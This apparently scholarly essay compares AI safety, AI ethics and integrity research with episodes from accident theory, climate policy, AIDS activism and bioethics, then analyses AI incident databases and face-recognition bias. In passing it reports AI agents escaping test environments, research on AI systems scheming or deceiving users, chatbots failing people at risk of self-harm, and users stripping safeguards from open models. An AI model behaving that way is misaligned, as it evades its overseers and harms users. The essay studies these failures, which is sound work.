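During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the launch signal instead, and pilots were starting nuclear-armed fighters when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Another case supports Perrow's point about safeguards. The air force kept a bomber circling over its radar station at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the station went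 silent, headquarters could check whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. Had one of them exploded, headquarters might have lost contact with the station and the bomber at the same moment, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, but the dispute continued. Someone who trusts good management can read the same files as proof that the safeguards, or at least the people, worked every time. A theory that accidents must eventually happen is also very hard to refute. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) were dissatisfied with both camps, and argued in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the Berkeley findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Air traffic control, for instance, is safe largely because its designers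 keep aircraft far apart, which loosens the coupling that worried Perrow.

The optimists had more success outside the universities. According to the American government's patient safety website, writers on health care cite high-reliability theory more often than Perrow. This is understandable, since a hospital manager can teach nurses to speak up but cannot stop offering surgery. Purcell, reviewing Sagan's book for military health staff in *The Limits of Safety*, thought both theories relevant to people who work in large medical organisations.

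The rivalry helped uncover failures. Perrow's theory gave Sagan a reason to search for close calls, and the Berkeley work gave him an opposing prediction to test. Without either, the files might have gone unread for much longer. But neither approach was well suited to an organisation that cuts corners under commercial or political pressure until it has an accident. Perrow himself regarded many of the worst disasters of the 1980s, including the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, as ordinary mismanagement rather than normal accidents, and the Berkeley group chose to study organisations with good safety records.

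The British sociologist Barry Turner had come closer to that subject in *Man-Made Disasters*, published in 1978, six years before Perrow's book. The paper *Barry Turner* calls him an under-acknowledged pioneer. Turner found in official accident reports that several groups had often held parts of the relevant information without putting them together, and that managers had dismissed complaints from outsiders. At Aberfan, in Wales, local people had warned about the coal waste above the village school before it slid down in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children.

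AI companies are harder to study in this way. Sagan worked from documents about 25 years old, many of which the law required the government to release. No such law applies to an AI company's internal records, and outsiders could investigate OpenAI's escaped agents only because the company had asked them to. Carrier crews repeat the same operations for years with equipment that changes slowly. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a good record with one model is weak evidence about the next. Both schools of accident research were trying to explain the same events, whereas safety and ethics researchers often study different harms, so a finding that embarrasses one community may not interest the other.

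### Climate policy and the taboo on adaptation

Two broad approaches can limit the damage from climate change. Mitigation cuts greenhouse gas emissions, and adaptation prepares for the changes that come anyway, for example with sea walls or drought-resistant crops. They are compatible, but for about fifteen years many people who wanted emission cuts avoided talking about adaptation because they feared that a public that felt protected would stop caring about the cause of climate change.

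Al Gore was the best-known of them. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), published shortly before he became American vice-president, he called belief in adaptation a kind of laziness. Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) replied in a *Nature* commentary, *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, that campaigners treated adaptation much as religious conservatives treat sex education, as a moral compromise that would only encourage the behaviour it was meant to make safer.

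People who raised adaptation risked being mistaken for climate sceptics. Pielke (2008), in *LA Times on Adaptation*, called himself and similar scholars "nonskeptical heretics" because they accepted the mainstream science but not the assumptions that had grown up around climate policy. He thought the most insidious of these was that any support for adaptation must reduce support for mitigation.

The fear had some basis. In 2002 the Bush administration, which had rejected the Kyoto treaty on emissions, sent the United Nations a report that emphasized how Americans could adapt to warming. Campaigners could reasonably see that as an excuse for not cutting emissions.

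The taboo also had a legal side. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 defines "climate change" as change that human activity causes by altering the atmosphere. Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining "climate change"*, argued that this definition created a bias against adaptation. Suppose a village floods every few years and warming makes the floods slightly worse. A higher embankment would protect the villagers from every flood, but only the slight worsening counts as climate change under the convention, so the embankment looks like poor value as climate policy even if it would save many lives.

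Pielke and colleagues gave three reasons why the taboo could not last. Cuts in emissions take decades to affect the climate. People were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as moving to the coast. And poor countries, which expected the worst damage, had started to demand help. Their example from the Philippines shows what officials could overlook because of the narrow focus. Officials there had begun to plan for a sea rising by one to three millimetres a year, but paid far less attention to groundwater pumping, which was causing the land to sink by several centimetres a year in places.

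By then opinion was shifting. The next year Gore told *The Economist* that he used to think "adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention" but had changed his mind, which Pielke reported with some satisfaction in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*. Governments agreed in 2010 to give adaptation the same priority as mitigation. Research and money have been slower to follow. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, found the literature on what adaptation could achieve "less well developed than for mitigation". In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that developing countries would need at least $310 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2023 they received $26 billion in public money from abroad.

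It is unclear how much of this shortfall is due to the taboo. Adaptation mostly protects people in particular places, many of them poor, so rich countries might have underpaid for it anyway. In 2015 Amanda Carrico and colleagues tested for the feared effect and found little sign that reading about adaptation lowers Americans' support for cutting emissions, a result much like Hoes and Gilardi's on headlines about extinction. The episode does show that a subject can become neglected merely because influential people believe it is a distraction, whether or not they are right.

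Neither AI community clearly corresponds to the people who wanted climate adaptation, since safety and ethics researchers have each called the other's subject a distraction. Either complaint could cause neglect if funders believed it. Emissions cuts and adaptation also address one physical process, whose speed scientists can measure, so researchers can estimate how much adaptation a given cut would save. They have no comparable model connecting biased hiring software with loss of control of AI. Climate advocates lost perhaps fifteen years to the taboo on adaptation and still had time to change course. Because AI changes within months, a much shorter silence could do as much harm.

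AI companies also differ from oil producers in whom they employ. Oil producers had an obvious interest in opposing mitigation, but they did not employ most climate scientists or the engineers who design flood defences. An AI company may employ safety researchers, ethics researchers and integrity staff at the same time, so a single manager who thinks one group's work is a distraction can end that work.

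### AIDS patients and the testing of drugs

In 1986 most people with AIDS died within two years of diagnosis, and doctors had no drug that slowed the disease. AZT was the first serious candidate, and *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) describes the trial that led to its approval. Researchers gave AZT to 145 patients and an identical-looking placebo to 137 others, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. In September a monitoring board found that 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT, and the researchers stopped the trial so that everyone could have the drug.

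Many patients thought the AZT trial should never have had a placebo group, since it could only succeed if enough people in that group died. Researchers saw a trial as an experiment, but for someone with months to live it was the only way to get a new drug. Douglas Richman, one of the AZT researchers, defended placebos on practical grounds. Doctors had believed in several earlier antiviral treatments that did more harm than the placebo when tested against one. AZT had shown no effect on infections for the first six weeks, so without a comparison group doctors might have discarded it as useless and toxic.

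At demonstrations, activists from the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) called the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, the "Federal Death Administration". The playwright Larry Kramer called Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, an incompetent idiot. Fauci later said that the two sides had been disgusted with each other, but that once things calmed down the scientists realised that much of the criticism was "absolutely valid".

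They listened partly because the activists had learned the science. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter for a film company when he joined ACT UP, stayed up one night listing the medical and bureaucratic terms he did not know, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist, took home a foot-high stack of papers about one drug and read it about ten times before it made sense. After that, she found, her Mohawk and seven earrings might put researchers off at first, but they usually engaged with her arguments.

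The activists also knew, as the researchers did not, that patients were cheating. Some shared their pills with other participants so that everyone would get at least a little of the drug, and in Miami they opened the capsules to taste whether the contents were bitter (AZT) or sweet (sugar). Officials had assumed that nobody would join a trial if they could get the drug elsewhere. In 1988 Martin Delaney, a San Francisco activist, disputed this in a speech to infectious disease specialists. He said that desperate people lied to get into trials, took other drugs in secret and dropped out when they found they were on the placebo. He argued that if people could get the drug another way, those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the rules. The next year Fauci backed a "parallel track" that gave promising drugs to people who could not join a trial. Some of his colleagues were appalled,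 but patients continued to enrol and the trials finished.

Other reforms followed, and in October 1990 *The New England Journal of Medicine* printed two articles in which prominent researchers and statisticians accepted much of what the activists wanted, including looser entry rules for trials and a role for patients in planning them. Many of these ideas were already routine in cancer research. One of the statisticians, David Byar, remarked that if AIDS researchers knew about them, they weren't using them. So the activists contributed partly by bringing practices from cancer research into AIDS research.

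Activists also drew attention to groups that were underrepresented in the trials. Black and Latino patients made up 42% of adult AIDS cases but only 20% of participants in the government's main trial network. Between 1988 and 1994 the white share of the network's new participants fell from 82% to 56%, and the ratio of men to women fell from about thirteen to one to about five to one. Epstein thinks the activists' pressure made the change seem necessary, though he does not give them all the credit.

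Epstein calls the settlement an "advisory jurisdiction", in Abbott's sense. But the activists sat on committees that decided which studies got funding, which gave them more influence over research than most integrity staff have over AI models.

The activists' biggest mistake was to treat a rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, as enough evidence that a drug worked. Waiting for patients to fall ill or die takes years, so activists and some scientists wanted the FDA to accept CD4 counts as a surrogate marker, a laboratory measurement that stands in for the patient's health. The FDA approved two more drugs mainly on that basis. Concorde, a British and French trial, then tested AZT in more than 1,700 participants who had the virus but no symptoms. Those who took AZT at once had higher CD4 counts than those who waited until they became ill, but they did not live longer.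 After three years, 92% of the early group and 93% of the others were alive.

Critics blamed the activists, and one researcher, Donald Abrams, complained that their insistence on markers had set AIDS research back ten years, which Epstein considers an exaggeration. Concorde was also an imperfect test. After an American trial reported benefits from early treatment, the organisers let participants with low CD4 counts switch to AZT, and 282 of the 872 people in the deferred group did so before becoming ill. Even so, the Treatment Action Group in New York, which included Harrington, concluded that it had believed too much hype. It began to demand large trials that followed patients until they fell ill or died, while activists in San Francisco, who were answering calls from dying people, continued to push for early access. In 1996 combinations that included a new class of drug began to save lives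 on a large scale, and the American death rate from the disease fell by almost half in a year. Doctors now judge these drugs mainly by another surrogate marker, the amount of virus in the blood, so the activists were wrong about CD4 counts but not about markers in general.

Gaining expertise had drawbacks for the activists too. Michelle Roland, who went from ACT UP to medical school, said she had seen colleagues "get seduced by the knowledge" and make very conservative arguments. As they came to think more like researchers, they could tell researchers less about patients. Ethics researchers who want to speak for people harmed by AI could face the same problem if companies or governments invite them to participate.

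People affected by AI systems have less bargaining power than the AIDS activists had. A drug trial cannot go ahead without volunteers, so researchers had to deal with the people who could persuade patients to enrol or stay away. A job applicant rejected by hiring software usually doesn't know the software was used, and the company can test the next version without her. Patients and researchers also wanted the same thing, a drug that works, whereas an employer may be satisfied with software that an applicant finds unfair. Finally, AI models change faster than drugs. AZT remained the same throughout the Concorde trial, which lasted about five years, but an AI company would have replaced its model many times in that period.

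The activists had much less success with companies than with the government. In 1991 Hoffmann-La Roche postponed the first trial of a drug of a kind that leading scientists considered very promising, without giving the researchers running the trial a reason they could understand. It then did nothing with the drug through 1992. Activists on the company's community advisory board resigned together and threatened a boycott, but they had no vote on what Roche developed. People outside an AI company are in much the same position, except that the FDA could prevent Roche from selling a drug until it had been tested, and most governments have no such power over an AI model.

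### Bioethics and the questions that committees could use

The first experts in bioethics ended up outside the field, unlike the outsiders in the AIDS dispute, who gained entry. Around 1960 scientists began to discuss cloning people, altering their genes and transplanting organs, and the public looked mainly to theologians to say whether this was right. *Religion Welcome Here* describes a "trinity of theologians" when the field began: an Episcopal minister, a Methodist professor and a Jesuit.

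The sociologist John Evans, who uses Abbott's theory, distinguishes arguments about ends from arguments about means in *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*. Arguments about ends concern what people should want from medicine, for example whether the purpose of altering genes should be health, economic efficiency or a better species. Arguments about means concern whether a technique safely serves a purpose that is taken as settled. Elsewhere he calls debates about ends "thick" and debates about means "thin". Theologians mostly argued about ends.

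According to a review of Evans's work in The Christian Century, scientists in the 1970s wanted to be in charge of the new genetics, and theologians accused them of hubris. In 1980 leaders of three large American religious organisations wrote to President Carter to warn against people who would play God. A government commission took up the complaint and decided that worries about playing God were really about safety, which scientists could investigate. Evans calls this a "transmutation" because the commission replaced the theologians' point with a minor part of it that fitted a principle already in use.

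Evans attributes theologians' loss of influence in America to a change of audience. Theologians had been writing for the public, but from the 1970s the main users of ethical advice were government commissions and the committees that review experiments on people. A committee with many proposals to review wants rules that it can apply to every case and defend to people of any religion or none, rather than a discussion of what a human being is. Evans does not think that growing secularism, or a diverse democracy's need for arguments that do not depend on one faith, fully explains the change. In research for *Playing God?*, he analysed writing on human genetic engineering from 1958 to 1995, and his early findings suggested that secular arguments about duties had become marginal as well.

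Bioethicists, then a new profession, relied mainly on a short list of principles, including respecting people's own decisions, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly. By the late 1970s the theologian James Gustafson already saw the field's questions narrowing. He compared the typical one, whether to switch off a particular patient's respirator, to asking whether a carpenter's helper should earn $8.20 or $8.55 an hour.

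Evans describes the settlement as a division into four jurisdictions. Bioethicists dominate research review and advice to hospitals. They also give much of the advice on public policy, where a few theologians remain. Theologians still have a place in the fourth jurisdiction, which he calls cultural bioethics, the open argument over what medicine should be for. That argument is supposed to shape the ends that the committees use, but he points out that nobody has checked whether the public holds the established principles.

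The narrower approach was good at catching certain abuses. From 1932 to 1972, American government doctors studied untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men in Alabama without telling them their diagnosis or treating them properly. A committee with a rule about informed consent can stop such a study without agreeing on the purpose of medicine. The approach works less well when a technique is safe and everyone consents. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Critics could easily object because his method was risky and his consent process misleading. If he had worked safely and honestly, critics relying only on thin principles would have had far fewer objections.

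The agenda did not narrow completely. In June 1983, 51 religious leaders and theologians signed a letter against changes to human genes that children would inherit. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that in 1985 three members of a government advisory group drafted a paragraph over lunch saying the group would not consider proposals for such changes for the time being, and that this paragraph guided policy at the National Institutes of Health until 2019. It left the question about ends unanswered, but in practice it gave the theologians most of what they had asked for.

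There is also a case for the narrowing. *On Religious Influence in Bioethics* defends secular argument as the fairest way for people with different religions to agree on rules that bind them all. Evans partly agrees, since he thinks a committee should not use a theological idea of autonomy unless most of the public shares it. The bioethicists also remained vulnerable after they won. According to the summary of Evans's later book, *The History and Future of Bioethics*, policy-makers have become less inclined to take their advice, and some observers see only Democratic and Republican bioethicists fighting each other.

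AI safety and AI ethics could both narrow in this way. A company deciding on a release can use a test score with a threshold more easily than an argument about whether anyone should build such a model. An employer can commission an audit of error rates more easily than a debate about whether software should judge job applicants. Researchers who want to be heard therefore have a reason to offer scores and audits, and may in time stop asking the larger questions.

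The comparison is weakest on who uses the advice. American officials answered to voters of every faith, so they wanted principles that looked neutral. An AI company answers to its owners and customers, and can choose experts whose idea of harm suits its plans. Theologians and bioethicists also mostly agreed on what the technology could do, while much of the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics is about what AI can do. The change in bioethics took about twenty years, long enough for Gustafson to notice it and object, whereas the American government changed its AI institute's priorities and name within a few months in 2025.

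## Research topics compared with recorded failures

Bioethics committees were good at catching the abuses their principles described but poor at raising questions the principles left out. To look for similar gaps in work on AI, several teams have compared the topics that experts and companies focus on with reported failures. Most of those reports come from the news, which is a poor sample of harm, so some of the gaps reflect missing records rather than missing research.

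### From a name to a safeguard

Coverage is how far experts have dealt with a kind of failure, and which experts did so. It has four steps: somebody names the failure, researchers study how it happens, somebody measures how often it happens and how much harm it does, and whoever controls the system guards against it.

Work on naming AI risks has advanced furthest. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects published lists of AI risks, and by 2026 it contained 1,725 entries from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. Few subjects are missing, though only 7% of the documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems themselves. The same name can also refer to different concerns. For example, "privacy" may mean that a model should not leak its training data, or that citizens should be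 free from government surveillance.

In one type of scam, a criminal clones a woman's voice and phones her mother for money. The repository has a category for this, and researchers know how voice cloning works. The scam is harder to measure, because embarrassed victims keep quiet and nobody counts the calls that fail. It is harder still to guard against, because the software's maker, the phone company and the bank could each do something, but each may think it is another's job. A risk can be named and still have no safeguard because different people control each step. An author can name a risk quickly, but a safeguard usually costs a company money, and the author cannot make the company pay.

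### How a failure gets into a database

An incident database is a public collection of reported cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose founders took the idea from aviation, where specialists investigate each crash and the industry learns from it. Members of the public send the AIID reports, mostly news articles, which editors check and group by event, but the database has no investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most contributors had sent only one report, while a handful had sent hundreds. Since 2023 the editors have also looked for public replies from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

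*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's monitor also held 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. It is larger mainly because software compiles it from a news service. The monitor groups articles into one incident only if they appear within four days of each other, so a death, the lawsuit that follows and a later magazine feature may count as three incidents.

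According to Mengesha and colleagues, a failure must meet six conditions to appear in either database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it, and tell others. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. When an American chatbot says something shocking, the case meets all six within days. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the bank eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern.

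Other kinds of failure are also scarce in the records. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for AI systems that deceive their users or pursue hidden aims, argues that news-based databases favour deaths and human stories over technical incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that slow or private harms rarely get reported. Only 2% of the AIID's cases arose before a system's release, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, although safety researchers do much of their work at that stage.

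Even a well-reported incident may reveal little about its cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that investigators would need activity logs, design details and sometimes the model's written reasoning, which companies rarely publish. New laws will not fill this gap soon. Under the European Union's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to the authorities, which have no duty to publish them. California's SB 53 covers only a few large developers and the most serious incidents.

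### Why a rising count can mislead

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reported AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. The rise may reflect more dangerous AI, wider use of it, or more interest from journalists, and a raw count cannot separate these causes.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate them for one kind of failure. They asked how many times a chatbot had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when an American user sought support. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some entries described a whole pattern of cases, so the estimated number of harmful conversations behind the entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

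They then made a separate estimate from company figures and surveys. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and how often its models gave poor answers in tests. Mengesha and colleagues extended these figures to all chatbots:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
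| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, total harm grew while harm per conversation fell. The figures probably overstate the level of harm, because OpenAI's tests used deliberately difficult conversations. The trend is also uncertain. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their estimates, they found a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and about a 10% probability that both had grown. The remaining cases were too close to classify. They declined to name a trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams because nobody knows how many attacks fail.

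Reporting can also fall as a technology becomes ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that public attention inflates the count, while routine failures stop making news. According to the paper, the missing cases probably greatly outnumber those added by public attention.

### Who misuses generative AI, and who gets hurt

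Individual cases are more informative than totals. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AIID and a similar collection called AIAAIC. Two of them classified the cases and discussed each disagreement until they settled it. For each case, they recorded one or more causes, the harm that resulted and who suffered it.

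The way people used the system contributed to 301 of the incidents. In 198 of those, a user meant to cause harm, typically by impersonating someone, running a scam or making sexual images of a person without consent. Faults in development or testing contributed to 118 incidents, including 56 in which a model stated falsehoods as fact. Design problems, mostly in how developers had collected their data, contributed to 112.

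Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subject of a fake video. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's abilities mainly protect its users, and that protecting everyone else requires attention to how people use the model. They also argue that developers have little incentive to protect these other people, since they are not customers.

Only 13 incidents involve safeguards that failed or caused trouble themselves. This is weak evidence that safeguards work, because news stories about scams seldom explain how the scammer got the software to produce what they needed. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make fake nude images, it was built on an openly available model, and people who run such a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

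An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found nearly the opposite, that most harm fell on the person using the system and little of it was intended. Li and colleagues think generative AI explains the difference. It probably explains much of it, since a hiring program, for example, can't be used to fake a voice. But some of the difference may come from the methods. The earlier study used a language model to classify its cases, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand and assumed the worst when the outcome was unclear.

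### Where expert attention and recorded harm differ

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared recorded harm with the risks that researchers and developers had written about. They took the researchers' risks from an earlier version of Slattery and colleagues' repository, which listed 967. They used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from developers' model cards on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Their record of harm was a set of 869 AIID incidents.

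The table lists their shares of recorded harm next to typical subjects of the three communities. The safety and ethics subjects come largely from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection of papers, and the integrity subjects from descriptions of platform work.

| Recorded harm | Share of incidents | AI safety | AI ethics | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 27% | Models that produce hateful text under attack | Bias and fairness | Hate and harassment |
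| System failures and limitations | 24% | Robustness, hidden goals, loss of control | Unequal error rates, accountability | Faults that abusers exploit |
| Malicious use | 22% | Weapons, cyberattacks, jailbreaking | Unethical requests to models | Scams, child sexual abuse, extremism |
| Misinformation | 13% | Hallucination | Damage to public information | False stories about elections |
| Privacy and security | 8% | Backdoors, memorised data | Data collection without consent | Stolen accounts |
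| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | Society after AGI | Labour, inequality, climate | Rarely a subject |
| Over-reliance and loss of agency | 2% | Sycophancy | Emotional dependence on chatbots | Safety of young users |

Every large category interests at least two communities, but differences appear within the categories. Almost all the system failures were ordinary, such as a warehouse robot bursting a can of bear spray and injuring workers. AI that pursues its own goals, a central concern of safety researchers, accounted for less than 1% of recorded harm. Malicious use was mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (15% of all incidents), followed by political disinformation and surveillance (7%). Almost none of it involved weapons or cyberattacks.

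Rao and colleagues call malicious use and misinformation blind spots. They have good evidence for developers, who devoted only 4% of their mentions to malicious use. However, many developers had merely copied their warnings, since 96% of the risk sections on model cards were exact duplicates. The evidence is much weaker for researchers, because malicious use made up 17% of the risks they mentioned, not far below its 22% share of incidents. A list of possible risks also need not match how often they occur, just as a medical textbook does not give the common cold more pages than cancer.

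The incidents that Rao and colleagues studied also date from before 2025. Malicious use has since become the largest category in the AIID, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, and the share of incidents involving fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

Research papers measure effort better than lists of risks do. Strauss and colleagues also searched their collection of company and university papers for words about medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and other subjects where deployed systems can do serious harm. These words appeared in 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers. They counted 22 papers on behavioural subjects such as persuasion and sycophancy, none of which covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the whole collection covered moderation and filtering, which integrity staff use routinely.

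The percentages are low partly because Strauss and colleagues measured work on each harm as a share of generative AI papers, most of which are about making the technology work better. The keywords were also narrow. A paper about patients would have counted as medical only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. But the absence of work on addiction and relationships is harder to dismiss, because families had begun suing Character.AI over harm to teenagers before the collection ended in March 2025.

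Fraud is the clearest case in which coverage depends on whose work is counted. Integrity staff have fought scams since the early days of eBay, but much of what they know is in confidential files, so a comparison based on papers and model cards will leave it out. The gap in published research is real, but it does not prove a lack of expertise.

### What companies will accept reports about

A company can hardly guard against failures that it won't let people report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined whether and how 264 AI companies let outsiders report security flaws, sometimes for a reward. They found that 36% had no channel for such reports and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

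Companies that did mention AI usually welcomed reports of familiar security problems. All nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine of the ten that mentioned model theft accepted reports of that. But only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them, as did only one of the seven that mentioned false statements by a model. Some companies said such behaviour was impossible to reproduce reliably or to repair with a single fix.

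Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 1,130 AIID incidents and 359 papers from four leading security conferences (their abstract gives 260 papers). About 320 of the incidents involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of those incidents, yet only 5% of companies accepted reports on them. More than half the papers dealt with technical attacks such as stealing a model, corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs. Model theft and misleading inputs together accounted for less than 10% of reported incidents.

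Policies also came later than research. Academics published the first attack for copying a model in 2016, but no company said clearly that it wanted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

The choice of sources explains some of the mismatch. Security conferences publish security papers, and a sample from FAccT would have included many papers on discrimination. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) draws a similar boundary when it tests a well-known list of security risks against reported cases. It excludes 2,394 cases, more than a third, because they involve harms such as biased hiring tools, which are not security flaws in a language model. A company may also handle toxic answers through its trust and safety team, or find them in its own tests, so the policies show which outsiders it will listen to, and perhaps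 pay, but not everything it does.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks and can face legal action for misleading them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these disclosures to find out which AI harms companies acknowledge. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and had language models label both with the repository's 24 kinds of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could check the company's filings from before and after the event.

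For half of these incidents, the company did not disclose that kind of risk either before or afterwards. Disclosure depended heavily on who would be harmed. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or concentration of power. In November 2024, for instance, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about that kind of output. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, a kind of risk that Alphabet did not mention in its filings.

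Companies had disclosed 1% of the harms to society beforehand. To test whether this could be chance, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the kinds of risk among each company's incidents in a given year. After shuffling, the figure was 29%. The most likely explanation is that the disclosure rule protects investors. A crash can lead to a recall and a lawsuit, while damage to a country's press rarely costs the company anything.

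Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents that filings did not cover fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that demeaned whole groups, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then, so companies now routinely warn shareholders about ethics researchers' central subject.

Disclosing a risk does not by itself prevent incidents, though. Tesla had disclosed the relevant kind of risk before 93% of its incidents. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents. The matching was also loose, since one general sentence about inaccurate AI could match many different errors. OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any publicly traded company except Alphabet, is missing because it was privately owned and filed no such reports.

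### Gaps in the research and gaps in the records

The databases probably did not create the disclosure gap. News coverage misses slow, widespread harm, so a fuller record would probably contain more of the kinds of incidents that companies leave out. The evidence that developers neglect malicious use is also strong, because journalists would have to exaggerate its share more than fivefold to account for the difference. But a slight exaggeration would be enough to explain the researchers' figure, and stories about deepfaked celebrities may well have caused one.

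Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks on researchers' lists but only 4% of recorded incidents. This gap probably comes from how incidents are recorded, because there is no single event to report when an illustrator gradually loses clients to image generators or a data centre produces emissions. Rao and colleagues reasonably treat researchers' interest in these harms as foresight.

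Counts are even less useful for judging catastrophes. A disaster with a 5% chance of happening each year has a 60% chance of not happening in ten years, in which case a database covering that decade would record no cases. The size of a harm also matters, not just its frequency. A failure with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing ten million people would kill 10,000 a year on average, but would probably not appear in the records for centuries.

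A low count of recorded failures can be a result of research. Airliners rarely crash, largely because engineers have spent decades investigating past crashes, and nobody treats the low crash rate as a reason to stop investigating. But an empty record does not show that a risk is large. For harms without recorded incidents, researchers have to rely on near misses, experiments and argument, which safety researchers tend to find more persuasive than ethics researchers or integrity staff do.

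## Four kinds of failure and who saw them coming

The history of a particular failure can sometimes show whether anyone had warned of it and whether the warning reached a person who could act on it, which a low count of incidents cannot show. The four histories below concern face analysis software that makes more mistakes with some people than with others, AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent, chatbots that flatter people in a mental crisis, and AI agents that left their test environments.

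### Faces that software gets wrong

Specialists in biometrics, the measurement of bodies to identify people, noticed unequal error rates before the AI ethics community had its own conferences. In 2012 Brendan Klare and colleagues showed that face recognition systems of the kind American police used were less accurate for women, Black people and adults under about 30. In 2015 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested nine programs that classify a person's sex and found that they were less accurate for women. But NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

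In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) cited both findings and set out to fill that gap. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale. They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The table gives the share of people whose sex each program got wrong.

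| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the overall rates would not have known about the problem. Darker-skinned women also had the highest error rates among the South African members alone, so differences in picture quality between countries did not explain it. When the paper appeared, Gebru worked in the research division of Microsoft, one of the companies she was auditing.

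*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three companies named in the first audit released new versions of their programs within seven months. When retested, their programs had lower error rates than the one from Amazon, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's engineers could have read the first paper as easily as IBM's did, so bad publicity probably mattered more than new knowledge.

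Guessing a person's sex is a different task from identifying the person, which is what police want to do. In 2019 NIST tested recognition programs on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Many programs mistook one Asian or Black person for another 10 to 100 times as often as they mistook one white person for another. By the end of that year, researchers had named, studied and measured the failure.

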